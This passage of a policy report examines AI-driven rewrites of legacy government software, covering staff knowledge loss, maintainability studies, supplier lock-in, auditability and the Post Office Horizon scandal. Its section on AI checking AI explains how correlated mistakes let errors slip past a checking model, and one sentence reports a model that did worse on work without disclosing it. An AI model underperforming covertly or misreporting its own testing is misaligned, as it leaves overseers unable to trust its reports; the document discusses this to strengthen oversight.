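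The agency's true loss of knowledge about its systems is probably between 29 and 42 percent. A reassigned programmer no longer works with the code, but colleagues can still call with questions.

A GAO audit of AI projects at the IRS found that staff left on short notice and those who remained didn't know enough to continue some of the projects (Washington Times, 2026). In some cases the agency could not tell whether a project was active, paused or cancelled. The agency's chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half the team had gone. The audit covers only recent AI tools, but the IRS's tax programs are older, larger and harder to learn.

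The IRS, however, says that the 2026 filing season went very well, and its chief, Frank Bisignano, told senators that the cuts had done no harm. A smooth season by itself proves little, because a program that nobody understands can keep running perfectly. But the agency also put that year's tax law changes into its systems. Staff should not be able to do this with a program that is dead in Naur's sense, so enough people evidently still knew how.

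The IRS was losing the people who knew its old code while its leaders planned to have AI convert it, though AI did not cause the departures. The combination is dangerous because, without those people, the agency can check a conversion only by comparing outputs, a comparison that doesn't show why a rule exists.

### How much AI can recover

Defenders of AI rewrites reasonably reply that few people understood the old systems either. Storey worries about a team losing its understanding of new code, but an agency whose COBOL maintainers have left already understands little of its old code. If a model can explain that code, the agency will understand more after the rewrite than before it.

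The old documentation is often little help. Lei and colleagues tested a model's explanations of 14 open-source COBOL projects and needed reliable human descriptions for comparison. Of 2,316 functions, only 243 had a comment that two reviewers agreed was correct. Another model scored the explanations, which averaged about 6 out of 10. It also rated the overall project descriptions, and for nine of 11 projects it scored the machine's description at least as high as the developers' own. The study's tools are now badly out of date, so current models should do better.

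In *CoSTAR*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three engineers, each with more than ten years of COBOL experience, rate summaries of 200 sections of a company's confidential business programs. The engineers did not know which of two models had written each summary. On the four-point scale, 3 means mostly accurate with minor imprecision, and 2 means notable errors. A small model that Lin and colleagues had trained for the task averaged 3.2 for accuracy and 3.1 for completeness, slightly better than the much larger model the company was using.

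A score of 3.2 is good, but the scores varied a lot. If they followed a bell curve, about one summary in six was nearer to "notable errors" than to "mostly accurate". COBOL is hard to summarise because it declares a field's size and decimal places in a different part of the program from the calculation that uses them. A summary that omits those details can mislead whoever rewrites the code. Neither model was among the strongest available in 2026. The small one ran on the company's own machines, so an agency could recover such knowledge without relying on an outside model supplier.

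The closest thing to a government example is APIS IT, a public company that runs computer systems for the Croatian state. Some of its mainframe jobs date from the early 1990s and had little or no documentation. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) reports that APIS IT tested Bob, IBM's coding agent, on more than 36 of these jobs and a larger program. Bob worked out how they ran and documented them in Croatian, with what IBM calls "100% operator verified accuracy". It also documented a 20-year-old application ten times faster than people could have by hand.

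This is a seller's account of its own product, based on an early preview version and details the customer supplied. IBM doesn't say how many operators checked the documents, how carefully they checked, or how many corrections they made first.

Even if the account is accurate, the case doesn't show that AI recovered lost knowledge. Operators could verify the documents only because they already knew what the jobs did. Bob turned what they knew and what was in the code into text that a newcomer can read. That is valuable, and an agency should do it while such people are still around. An agency whose experts have all left would have to check the text another way, for example by using it to predict what the old program will do with a new case and then running the program on that case.

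A model can explain the code to staff and, in large part, the legal rules, since it can compare the program with the statute and list where they differ. It is less able to explain the reasons behind past decisions, which it can recover only from old memos, tickets and court files, if the agency kept them. Staff also still have to understand the documents they are given. The second group of compiler writers in Naur's 1985 paper had plenty of documents and still did not fully grasp the compiler's design. However, they had no model to question, and being able to question one may turn out to be the biggest improvement since then.

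### Two agencies with the same code

Two hypothetical agencies, Eastern and Western, pay unemployment benefits with identical Java programs written by the same model. Employees at Eastern wrote the specification and the tests, and questioned the model about its code until they could explain it. At Western, a contractor did all that work and delivered the code, tests and documents in full.

If the legislature raises the maximum weekly benefit from $500 to $520, both agencies ask the model for the change, run the tests and finish within a day. As long as changes are this simple, the agencies look equally capable.

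Suppose a new law lets claimants keep the first $100 of the earnings they "receive" in a week, instead of the first $50. The program counts wages in the week the person did the work, so the new wording may conflict with it. Staff at both agencies would learn of this from a good model. Eastern's staff had put the counting rule into the specification with a note on the 1994 court case, so they know to ask their lawyers whether the new law overrides the ruling. Western's staff can use the model to confirm that the program counts by week of work, but not to find out whether that rule came from a court ruling, a statute or a programmer's own choice. They can search the agency's files, ask the contractor if the same people still work there, or guess.

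The tests are also a problem. If 60 of them fail after the change, some may fail because the law is different now and others because the change contains a mistake. Eastern's staff wrote the tests and can tell the two groups apart. Western's staff may be tempted to let the model update all 60, which would make the mistakes part of the standard that later versions have to meet. Osmani warns about this case because no test can show whether the changes to the tests were necessary.

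Because the agencies have the same code, nobody could discover the difference between them by inspecting it. The difference isn't permanent. If Eastern's authors all leave within five years, its main remaining advantage over Western will be better notes. Western can also catch up, provided that its contract gave it the files. A few employees could go through the specification rule by rule with a model's help, check each rule against the old program's recorded outputs and look up the reasons for it in the files. That might take months, but it would cost far less than another rewrite.

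### How an agency can keep its understanding

The experiments did not follow professional teams for years, so the advice that follows from them rests partly on reasoning.

Employees should decide what goes into the specification and the hardest tests for any rule that affects how much money someone gets. A model can draft both, but caseworkers and lawyers should choose the difficult cases, because doing so teaches them where the rules are difficult. Every rule should include the reason for it and a reference to the law or ruling behind it. Recording the reason on the day of the decision takes only a sentence, and without that record it would take a historian's skills to reconstruct 20 years later.

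Storey suggests that at least one person on the team should fully understand each AI-written change before it ships. If an agency applied this rule to every line, reviewers would soon approve changes they hadn't read. It makes more sense to enforce the rule strictly for the core calculations, which take weeks to read, and to rely mainly on tests elsewhere.

An agency can also measure its staff's understanding directly. Once or twice a year, two employees who did not work on a program could take a copy of it and, without AI, redo an update that a past change in the law required. A colleague would record how long they take and how many faults they introduce. If the time grows from year to year, so does the gap in staff understanding. If they can't make the update at all, the agency learns this before an emergency.

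The people who know the old system should stay until it no longer runs in parallel with the new one, and new staff should learn by working beside them, the only method Naur trusted. Keeping ten experienced people for an extra year at $200,000 each would cost $2 million, about what the imagined unemployment agency with the half-finished rewrite pays for a month of its mainframe.

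## Whether machine-written code is harder to maintain

Even staff who understand a program may find it slow and risky to change if the code is tangled. If models write tangled code, an agency will need more outside help after a rewrite than it planned for, possibly from the company whose model wrote the code.

### How to measure maintainability

The most direct way to measure maintainability is to have programmers change the code, time them and count the faults they introduce. This is expensive, so researchers often measure features of the code that tend to make changes harder.

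Complexity and duplication are two signs that code may be hard to maintain. Complexity is usually measured for each function, a named block of code that does one job. The score is one plus the number of decisions the function makes, so a function with 15 decisions scores 16. Duplication makes updates error-prone. If a benefit rate appears in five places, a programmer who updates only four of them leaves an error. CodeHealth, a tool from the Swedish company CodeScene, checks for more than 25 such warning signs and gives each file a score from 1 to 10. These scores can only predict trouble, since a function with 15 decisions may correctly implement a law with 15 exceptions.

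It also matters when maintainability is measured. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied the growth of an IBM operating system, observed in the 1970s that people have to keep changing any program they use, and that the program grows more complex as they change it unless somebody works to simplify it. Tax and benefit programs change whenever the law does, so one that is easy to change on delivery may be hard to change ten years later.

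### Professionals changing AI-assisted code

The best controlled experiment on this question is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), which had two phases and 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 76 working versions, 39 with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these versions at random and added another feature to it. None of them could use AI, so the results show how easily a person can change code that someone else wrote with AI.

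| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to make the change | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth afterwards | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of lines that the tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The developers who received AI-assisted code were faster at the median, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants took breaks, and many of those had to estimate their own working time. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that AI-assisted code is much harder to maintain, but it can't rule out that the code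 is modestly harder to maintain.

The code itself showed small signs of trouble. Of the developers who extended AI-assisted code, 55 percent made an already complex function worse, compared with 31 percent of the others. Those who extended AI-assisted code also cleaned up such functions more often, at 20 percent compared with 9 percent.

The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and Borg and colleagues warn that it largely predates autonomous agents. The most common assistant was GitHub Copilot, which mainly suggested code while a person typed, so people saw most of the code as it was added. In an AI rewrite today, an agent may write thousands of lines before anyone looks at them.

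### What happened in working projects

Field studies cover more code and longer periods, but it is harder to tell from them what caused what.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Code changes per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of them. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

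That is good news about sudden breakage but weak evidence about maintainability, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Teams reverse changes that break something right away, but seldom those that will slow their work a year later. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, and the data can't show whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

The share of changes that any person reviewed also fell, from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. Fewer people could have noticed if the code was slowly getting worse.

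Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44 percent in the company's projects started since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, which is recent by government standards.

An earlier study with the same lead author, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), found more signs of decline. It compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Cursor projects added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Automatic warnings about the code rose by 30 percent and its total complexity by about 42 percent, and both stayed high.

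Larger programs have more total complexity, so the researchers adjusted for project growth. Cursor still raised complexity by about 9 percent, which is a better estimate of the tool's effect on the code. They also estimated that doubling a project's complexity cuts the code added the following month by almost two-thirds. But complexity would have had to triple to cancel the speed gained from Cursor, so probably many developers had stopped using it. Half of the projects had no more than three contributors, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

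Other researchers measure how soon somebody changes AI-written code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers changed files written by agents less often than files written by people. This could mean that the code was correct, but it could equally mean that nobody used it or that nobody understood it well enough to change it.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that such figures are unreliable on their own. In one project, later changes affected 17 percent of the lines that AI wrote under human supervision and 93 percent of the lines that people wrote. In another, the figures were 73 percent and 1 percent. In both papers, people made most of the later changes to agent-written code, 83 percent in one and almost nine in ten in the other, so an agency should budget for human maintenance after an AI rewrite.

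### Agents that extend their own code

Laboratory tests can follow a program through many rounds of change with no person involved. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each of which grows in three to eight stages. In one problem, a tool that searches Python files later has to handle five more languages. The agent doesn't see later stages in advance and has to build on its own earlier code.

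No model passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of the stages. Old tests run again at each new stage, so one early mistake can lower all the later scores.

The study's main measure of quality is erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complicated functions, those with complexity above 10. The measure weights each function by its complexity multiplied by the square root of its length. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 12 and four functions of 25 lines with complexity 3. The large one weighs 12 × 10 = 120, and the small ones weigh 3 × 5 = 15 each, or 60 together. Only the large one has complexity above 10, so erosion is 120/180, or 67 percent.

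Erosion averaged 68 percent in the agents' code and 34 percent in 473 open-source Python projects. It rose during 77 percent of the agents' runs but in only 53 percent of the human projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

The agents in these runs were told to solve the task, and their instructions didn't mention quality. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 49 to 21 percent, lower than the average human project's, but it passed all the tests at only 9 percent of the stages instead of 15 percent. With the list, most models' code started out better but still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate.

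Newer models don't always write tidier code. Erosion fell from 73 percent with OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Codex to 49 percent with GPT 5.5, but rose from 70 percent with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 76 percent with Opus 4.7. Both companies have since released stronger models that the study doesn't cover.

Two other tests measured whether agents find it harder to work on agent-written code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) ran each task twice, once on the code as human developers had left it at that point and once on the code produced by the agent's own earlier changes. Agents did worse on their own code, so tests that always start from human code overstate how well agents can maintain a program over time.

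*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that agents' follow-up changes often cost more when they built on an agent's work than on a person's, even after a single earlier change. The researchers think these costs are likely to compound over many edits, though they tested only one follow-up change at a time. Only agents made the follow-up changes, so the result may not hold for people.

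### Why the results differ

| Evidence | Who made the later changes | How long | Result for AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Professionals without AI | One change | No clear difference |
| He and colleagues, software company | Developers, increasingly with AI | 28 months | Reversals flat, less human review |
| He and colleagues, Cursor projects | Open-source developers | At least five months after adoption | More warnings and complexity |
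| Orlanski and colleagues | Agents alone | Three to eight stages | Quality fell in about three-quarters of runs |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The professionals in *Echoes of AI* changed the code once, but the growth in complexity that Lehman described takes many rounds of changes to appear. The people who wrote the AI-assisted versions also saw the code as it was added, whereas the benchmark agents had no reviewer and could not see the tests.

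The studies also used different measures. Reversal rates don't reflect a slow decline in code quality, while complexity scores do but may exaggerate the harm, since a programmer or a model can often work with a complex function.

On this evidence, a new AI rewrite overseen by competent people is probably about as easy to change as a program written by people. If unsupervised agents then make every change, it will probably get worse faster than human code. A government program could need updating for dozens of changes in law, so how the agency makes those updates will matter more than who wrote the first version.

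Unlike the benchmark agents, an agency has the old program's outputs to test against and knows nearly all the current rules at the start, so it can design for them together. But it does not know what future laws will require, just as the agents did not know what the later stages would require.

Code that people write isn't always tidy either, as the IRS's Java files showed, and most COBOL systems have had decades of patches.

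AI also cuts the cost of the simplifying work that Lehman thought necessary. At the rate Anthropic paid to migrate Bun, simplifying the IRS's 146,000 lines of tax logic would cost about $24,000 in model use. The agency would then have to check the simplified program against the previous one, which would cost far more, and its staff would have to learn the new layout. The IRS could reasonably do this every few years, one module at a time.

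### Old programs in a new language

A rewrite can also be hard to maintain because it is too faithful to the original. An invented example shows how. The imagined unemployment program ignores the first $50 of a claimant's weekly earnings and deducts the rest from the benefit. In COBOL, the rule might look like this:

```cobol
IF WK-EARN > 50
    COMPUTE WK-DED = WK-EARN - 50
ELSE
    MOVE ZERO TO WK-DED
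END-IF
```

A converter that follows fixed rules might produce Java like this:

```java
if (compare(mem, 112, 5, 50) > 0) {
    store(mem, 117, 5, subtract(load(mem, 112, 5), 50));
} else {
    store(mem, 117, 5, 0);
}
```

The numbers 112 and 117 are positions in a block of memory that copies the old program's data layout, and 5 is the length of each field. To understand the code, a programmer has to look up what is stored at position 112, which is probably easy only for someone who already knows COBOL.

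A current model would more likely write something like this:

```java
BigDecimal deduction(BigDecimal earnings) {
    return earnings.subtract(EARNINGS_ALLOWANCE).max(BigDecimal.ZERO);
}
```

If a new law raises the allowance to $100, a programmer changes one named value in the model's version. In the converter's version, the figure 50 appears twice. If the programmer changed only the first, the program would deduct $70 from a claimant who earned $120, instead of the correct $20.

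The converter's version keeps the five-digit fields, so it cuts off oversized numbers exactly as the COBOL did. The model's version has no such limit, and only testing can show whether that matters.

*SEDCoT* makes a sensible distinction between the two methods. If nobody will read the translated code, only accuracy matters, as with a compiler's output. But the agency must then keep making its changes in COBOL, so it still needs COBOL programmers. If people have to work on the translated code, readability matters more than a small gain in accuracy, because they can find and fix mistakes in code they can read.

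Models don't always produce natural code either. A model that translates one COBOL paragraph at a time, without an overall design, can keep the old program's structure, much as a converter does.

Code also has to be readable to the staff an agency already has. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked experienced COBOL developers to rank three models' code for correctness, readability and adherence to COBOL conventions. On every Java-to-COBOL translation task, the developers preferred the code from a small model specially trained on COBOL to that from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two general-purpose models that are now old. An agency with plenty of COBOL staff could therefore have a model tidy its COBOL instead of replacing it, although it would still lose those staff as they retire.

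### Who must be able to change the code

An agency's dependence on AI companies for maintenance varies with who can change the code. If its own staff can change it by hand, the agency doesn't need an AI company, at least for small changes. If they can't but any good model can, the agency depends on the AI industry, though it can still choose among suppliers. It is locked in to one company only if that company's models handle the code much better than everyone else's.

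The closest test of that last possibility comes from Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*. They took functions from real projects in the programming language Rust and had five models each write its own version of them, which had to pass the projects' tests. Each model then had to make the same change to every version, including its own.

The four open-weight models tended to change less of their own code than of other models' code. This was true in 14 of 16 comparisons, seven of them statistically significant, and the difference was as large as 14 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. The extra edits often had nothing to do with the task. For example, Olmo 3 7B, a small model, renamed a variable in another model's code from "tmp_dir" to "td" unprompted. Needless edits give reviewers more to read and can introduce new faults.

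Telling the models to make the smallest possible edit did not reliably help, but extra training halved the size of Olmo 3's edits. Larger edits were not always worse, since the models did not consistently pass more tests on their own code. Zhong and colleagues tested mostly small models on functions of 20 to 200 lines, so the result is only weak evidence about large systems. It suggests that a new supplier's model would be slightly clumsy at maintaining the code, which would add little to the cost of switching.

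Models may be slightly better at maintaining code written by earlier models from the same developer. Olmo 3.1 made smaller edits to code from its predecessor, Olmo 3, than to code from the other companies' models. If this holds for larger models, an agency that stays with its supplier when a model is retired will keep some of this advantage. If it doesn't, code that only the model that wrote it can maintain would be a problem even for an agency that stays, because that model will be retired within a few years.

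An agency could run a better test on its own software. Two suppliers' models, A and B, would each rewrite the same program, and the agency would check both versions against the original. Each model would then update both versions to reflect a set of past changes in the law, and the agency would check the results with hidden tests. The figures below are invented.

| Share of changes made correctly | On A's version | On B's version |
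|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 86% |
| Model B | 78% | 80% |

An agency that moved from A to B and kept A's code would see its success rate fall from 90 to 78 percent. Only 3 of those 12 points are lock-in from familiarity with the code. The other 9 reflect A's better average performance, since A beats B by 12 points on A's version and by 6 on B's. The agency could recover those 9 points by choosing a stronger replacement.

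About fifty past changes would probably be enough to reveal a familiarity gap of 20 points, and a gap that large ought to affect the choice of supplier. A gap of 3 points would take far more changes to detect and would hardly matter. A few employees should make some of the same changes by hand, because the agency would still depend on AI companies if every model could maintain the program but no employee could.

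## Whether auditors can examine the software

Auditors, courts and the people whose money a program handles have to be able to check that it is correct. Staff may find the program easy to change and still be unable to prove this to them. The fourth premise of the dependence argument is that AI rewrites make checking harder.

### Four conditions

A program is auditable if it meets four conditions:

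- Access: the examiner can get the code, the history of its changes and the records it produced.
- Reasons: the examiner can work out why each rule is there.
- Independent testing: someone who works for neither the supplier nor the project team can run the program on cases of their own choosing.
- Responsibility: a named person approved the program and has to answer for its results.

Suppose an agency tells a woman that its unemployment program overpaid her by $1,900 and asks for the money back. If all four conditions hold, an examiner can rerun her claim on the version of the software in use at the time, find the rule that reduced her benefit, trace it to the statute and question the official who approved it. If the agency can't supply the code or the records, she has to rely on its word that she owes the money, and the agency may itself be relying on its supplier's word.

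### How public auditors examine systems today

Public auditors mostly examine the controls around a program, such as who may change it, whether a second person approves each change and how quickly the agency repairs security faults. They seldom read the code itself, and they usually check a sample. *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes how the tax inspector general, TIGTA, examined seven IRS systems and found that six had critical vulnerabilities the agency had not fixed within the required 30 days.

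Auditors also test what a system produces. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* covers a TIGTA review of an IRS chatbot that found 29 responses with too little information and 44 keywords or questions the chatbot did not recognise. TIGTA did read some of the new tax engine's code, but the faults it reported were stylistic, which don't show whether the engine calculates tax correctly.

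All these methods work as well on machine-written code as on any other code. An IRS conversion would also fall within the auditors' normal work, since TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2026 List of Planned Projects* (2025) has a chapter on IT modernization. But an audit of controls depends on the records an agency keeps, and auditors can find no problems with the controls even when the program miscalculates.

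### The Post Office Horizon case

The best-known failure to examine a supplier's software involved Horizon, a till and accounting system without AI. Fujitsu built and maintained it, and the British Post Office ran its branches on it from 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to cover the shortfalls Horizon showed, many of which did not exist. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) puts the number of subpostmasters convicted at more than 900.

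Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and they could remotely add transactions to a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In autumn 2010 Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a fault that had left the accounts of about 60 branches wrong. Their notes included a warning that publicity could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. That October a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. Nobody told the jury about the fault. It was in a newer version of Horizon than her branch had used, but it would have damaged the prosecution's claim that the system was reliable.

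Subpostmasters could not find such faults themselves because Fujitsu held the code, the error log and the full transaction records. The Post Office could request extracts from those records, but its contract limited how many it could get without paying extra, and a defendant saw only what the Post Office requested and handed over.

In 2012 the Post Office hired forensic accountants, Second Sight, to investigate Horizon. They reported a year later on faults that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office withheld some of the files Second Sight requested and ended its contract in 2015. A proper examination came only when 555 people sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Most of the claimants' £58 million settlement went on the cost of the case.

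Three of the four conditions failed. Outsiders had no real access to the code or its error log. For years the main technical evidence in court came from a Fujitsu engineer, and nobody independent had tested the system. No one at the Post Office or Fujitsu answered for the figures, and subpostmasters paid for them instead. Fujitsu had not settled its share by June 2026, when a committee of MPs urged it to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Reasons mattered least, because the dispute was about faults in the system and rarely about why it had a particular rule.

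The Post Office has also found it hard to replace Horizon. More than six years after the judgment, part of the replacement contract was still unsigned, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

### What courts assume about computers

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that English courts presume a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption is reasonable for a speed camera that a defendant's expert can test, but it works badly when the other side's supplier holds all the evidence of a fault.

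Until 1999 the law was stricter. Section 69 of a 1984 act required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly and that nobody had used it improperly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. The commission had reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data-entry mistakes, but Horizon's errors often fit neither description. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the commission's conclusions incorrect. It also points to a more recent fault in the courts' own IT system, which caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden from view, and which officials covered up.

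It is not clear how much the legal presumption that computers are reliable contributed to the subpostmasters' convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published by Post Office Scandal, a site that has followed the affair closely, notes that as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Courts believed the Horizon software because the Post Office and a Fujitsu engineer vouched for it. Under the old section 69, the Post Office would probably have produced a certificate from Fujitsu. Restoring the section would help defendants only if it also gave them access to the error log.

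Britain has done more to redress the individual injustices than to fix the rules behind them. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed the convictions without requiring each person to appeal. In July 2025, a public inquiry published the first volume of its final report, which covers the harm done and compensation. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a dashboard that tracks the inquiry's recommendations.

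The presumption that computer evidence is reliable remains in force. The ministry asked for evidence on changing it in January 2025. A year later peers proposed bringing back section 69, but in the March debate they expected the government to act through court procedure rules instead (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). One peer complained that this "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made that June, do not address computer evidence.

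Courts in some other countries require more. In the same debate, a peer summarised a letter in which the minister said that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German courts require a system to have passed formal tests (Parallel Parliament).

Baroness Kidron, one of the campaigners, asked how a person accused because of a computer fault could prove the fault without proper access to the system. The woman with the $1,900 demand would have the same problem. If an AI rewrite caused the error, it could affect thousands of people at once, and each would have to persuade the agency separately.

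### What changes when a model writes the code

Auditors' access to some of what they need depends on the contract, not on who or what wrote the code. An agency with the right data rights can hand over machine-written Java as easily as any other Java.

AI agents write code far faster than anyone can read it, and at one software company that told its engineers to double their output, people reviewed a shrinking share of the changes. An agency's record that somebody approved each change may therefore be weaker evidence than it used to be. Auditors have always worked from samples, so they can manage this if they concentrate on the code that decides how much people pay or receive. They should also ask reviewers to explain a few of the changes they approved, since a signature doesn't prove that anyone understood the code.

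Authorship of code is hard to prove afterwards, as Goodwin and Salem and others argued when the government banned Claude. This doesn't matter for most audits, because auditors can identify a wrong deduction without knowing who wrote the code. It matters when someone finds a pattern of mistakes. Suppose testers discover that one version of a model, working from one set of instructions, dropped a minimum-payment rule from a program. The agency will want to check every other file that the same version wrote from those instructions. It can list those files quickly if it recorded the model and instructions for each one, but otherwise it has to check every file.

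Records of where code came from, usually called provenance records, are easy to make while a model is writing the code and nearly impossible to reconstruct later.

Auditors may need the prompts to learn why the software follows a particular rule. For example, an engineer might tell the model to count severance pay as wages because the agency's lawyers decided so on 3 March. The new code will contain the rule but perhaps not the reason, and the prompt may be the only written record of the lawyers' decision. Deleting it would then remove the link between the rule and the law. A human programmer might have been given the same instruction in conversation, with no written record, so working with a model gives the agency evidence it might otherwise never have had, as long as it keeps the prompts.

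An auditor can also ask a model why the code does something. The answer may be right, but it is a new interpretation of the code, not a record of why it was written that way. If the model offers a plausible legal reason for a rule that an engineer included by mistake, the explanation makes the mistake harder to find. An auditor should accept the explanation only after checking it against the statute or a document from when the code was written.

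### AI that checks AI

Because people can't read everything that models produce, agencies will want other models to check it. Alberta already does this with spending data, as Glubish (2026) explains in *Alberta Built Open-Source AI Tools to Help Canadians Follow Public Money*. One agent breaks a question into smaller tasks, and other agents fetch the data and draft answers. A separate agent then redoes the analysis from scratch and challenges the result. The finding is released if the two analyses agree, and a person decides if they don't.

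Having two agents handle each case and sending only their disagreements to human reviewers catches the random slips that models make and keeps the reviewers' list short. However, a mistake that both agents make never reaches a person. Two agents built on the same model are likely to make some of the same mistakes, particularly where a law is ambiguous or a document is misleading.

Suppose a rewrite contains 10,000 rules. The model that wrote it got 100 of them wrong, and the checker also misjudges 100. The two sets of mistakes are independent in the first column below, and half of them are common to both in the second.

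| | Unrelated mistakes | Half in common |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements that a person reviews | about 200 | about 100 |
| Wrong rules that pass unnoticed | about 1 | about 50 |

The second system lets through about 50 times as many errors as the first, even though it produces half as many disagreements. A low rate of disagreement is therefore poor evidence that the code is correct.

Programmers working separately also make the same mistakes. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities independently write 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been unrelated. An agency that replaced the checking model with a second team of programmers would reduce shared mistakes but not eliminate them.

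Using a model from a different company to check the code should also help, though companies train their models on much of the same public text. A better safeguard is to have the checker work out the answer from the statute, or compare the program's results with those recorded from the old one, so that it has evidence from outside the code. A checker that only reads the new code and judges whether it looks right can easily be misled in the same way as the model that wrote it.

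One example from Glubish's own findings is a charity that reported spending $222 billion in a year when its revenue was $1.8 million. Alberta's tools checked every filing against the ten arithmetic rules printed on Canada's tax form for charities, and this charity's filing passed them all because the incorrect figures still added up. A separate check against the charity's other years revealed the error.

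The agency should also have people examine some of the cases on which the models agree. In the example above, the models agree on about 9,900 rules, and 50 of those are wrong. A random sample of 600 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 50.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse on some work without disclosing it, which is another reason not to rely on a model's report that it has tested its own code.

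### Why new code may be easier to audit

The opposing argument starts from the software auditors examine now, which is often COBOL with no reliable documentation and no record of why people changed it.

| | Undocumented COBOL | AI rewrite, code only | AI rewrite with full records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The agency has the code; few examiners can read it | Readable, if the contract covers it | Readable, with every change dated |
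| Reasons | Mostly lost | Lost, unless comments give them | Each rule linked to a law or decision |
| Independent testing | Possible, but slow to set up | Possible | Quick: tests and past cases are ready to run |
| Responsibility | The approvers have usually left | Whoever accepted delivery | A name against each change |

Even the middle column is a modest improvement, because far more people can read Java. The last column is much better than anything most agencies have had. It is also achievable, because the tools can make these records as they work, while programmers under deadline tend to skip them.

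Auditors can use AI as well. An inspector general could have a second company's model read an entire program, list its rules and compare them with the statute, without the supplier's help. Alberta's work shows how cheap this kind of examination has become. Glubish says the whole spending analysis cost about $2,000 in computing and AI use. The analysis found 54,010 discrepancies in five years of charity filings. It also found that the federal grants file records amendments in three different ways, so adding up every row gives $921.6 billion instead of the correct $775.8 billion.

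These findings are about data, which is easier to check than code, and they come from the minister whose staff built the tools. They are still good evidence because the data and code are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis. Federal auditors had the same file for years.

In the hackathon that Alberta ran with these tools, a five-person company used AI once, to turn messy records into a map of who was connected to whom. Every later answer came from following the map step by step without AI, so a person could retrace it. An AI rewrite works in the same way. The model finishes its work before the first payment, and the payment program follows fixed steps that an examiner can repeat. This makes the program much easier to audit than a system in which a model decides each claim.

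AI rewrites weaken audits only when they arrive without their records. That could happen often, since an agency can run the program without the records and won't notice they are missing until a dispute.

### Whether rules on government AI cover an ordinary program

Governments have written a lot of policy on their own use of AI, but it mostly covers systems that use AI while they run, rather than programs written by AI.

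The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a useful test because it has a detailed AI policy and plans to convert old code. Its February 2026 policy follows the White House budget office's definitions, which exclude from AI any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules" (IRS, 2026). A finished Java program that calculates tax follows fixed rules, so it isn't AI in the ordinary sense. A lawyer could argue that rules written down by a model are not "human-defined", but the rules come from tax law and the old program, and the rest of the definition describes systems that learn, perceive or act with some independence. The policy also applies only to the parts of a system that depend on AI.

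However, the policy covers any "use case", meaning a specific scenario in which the agency uses AI for its work, and using a model to convert tax code looks like one. The consequences depend on who does the converting.

| Situation | Must the IRS list it as an AI use? |
|---|---|
| IRS staff convert a program with an approved model | Probably |
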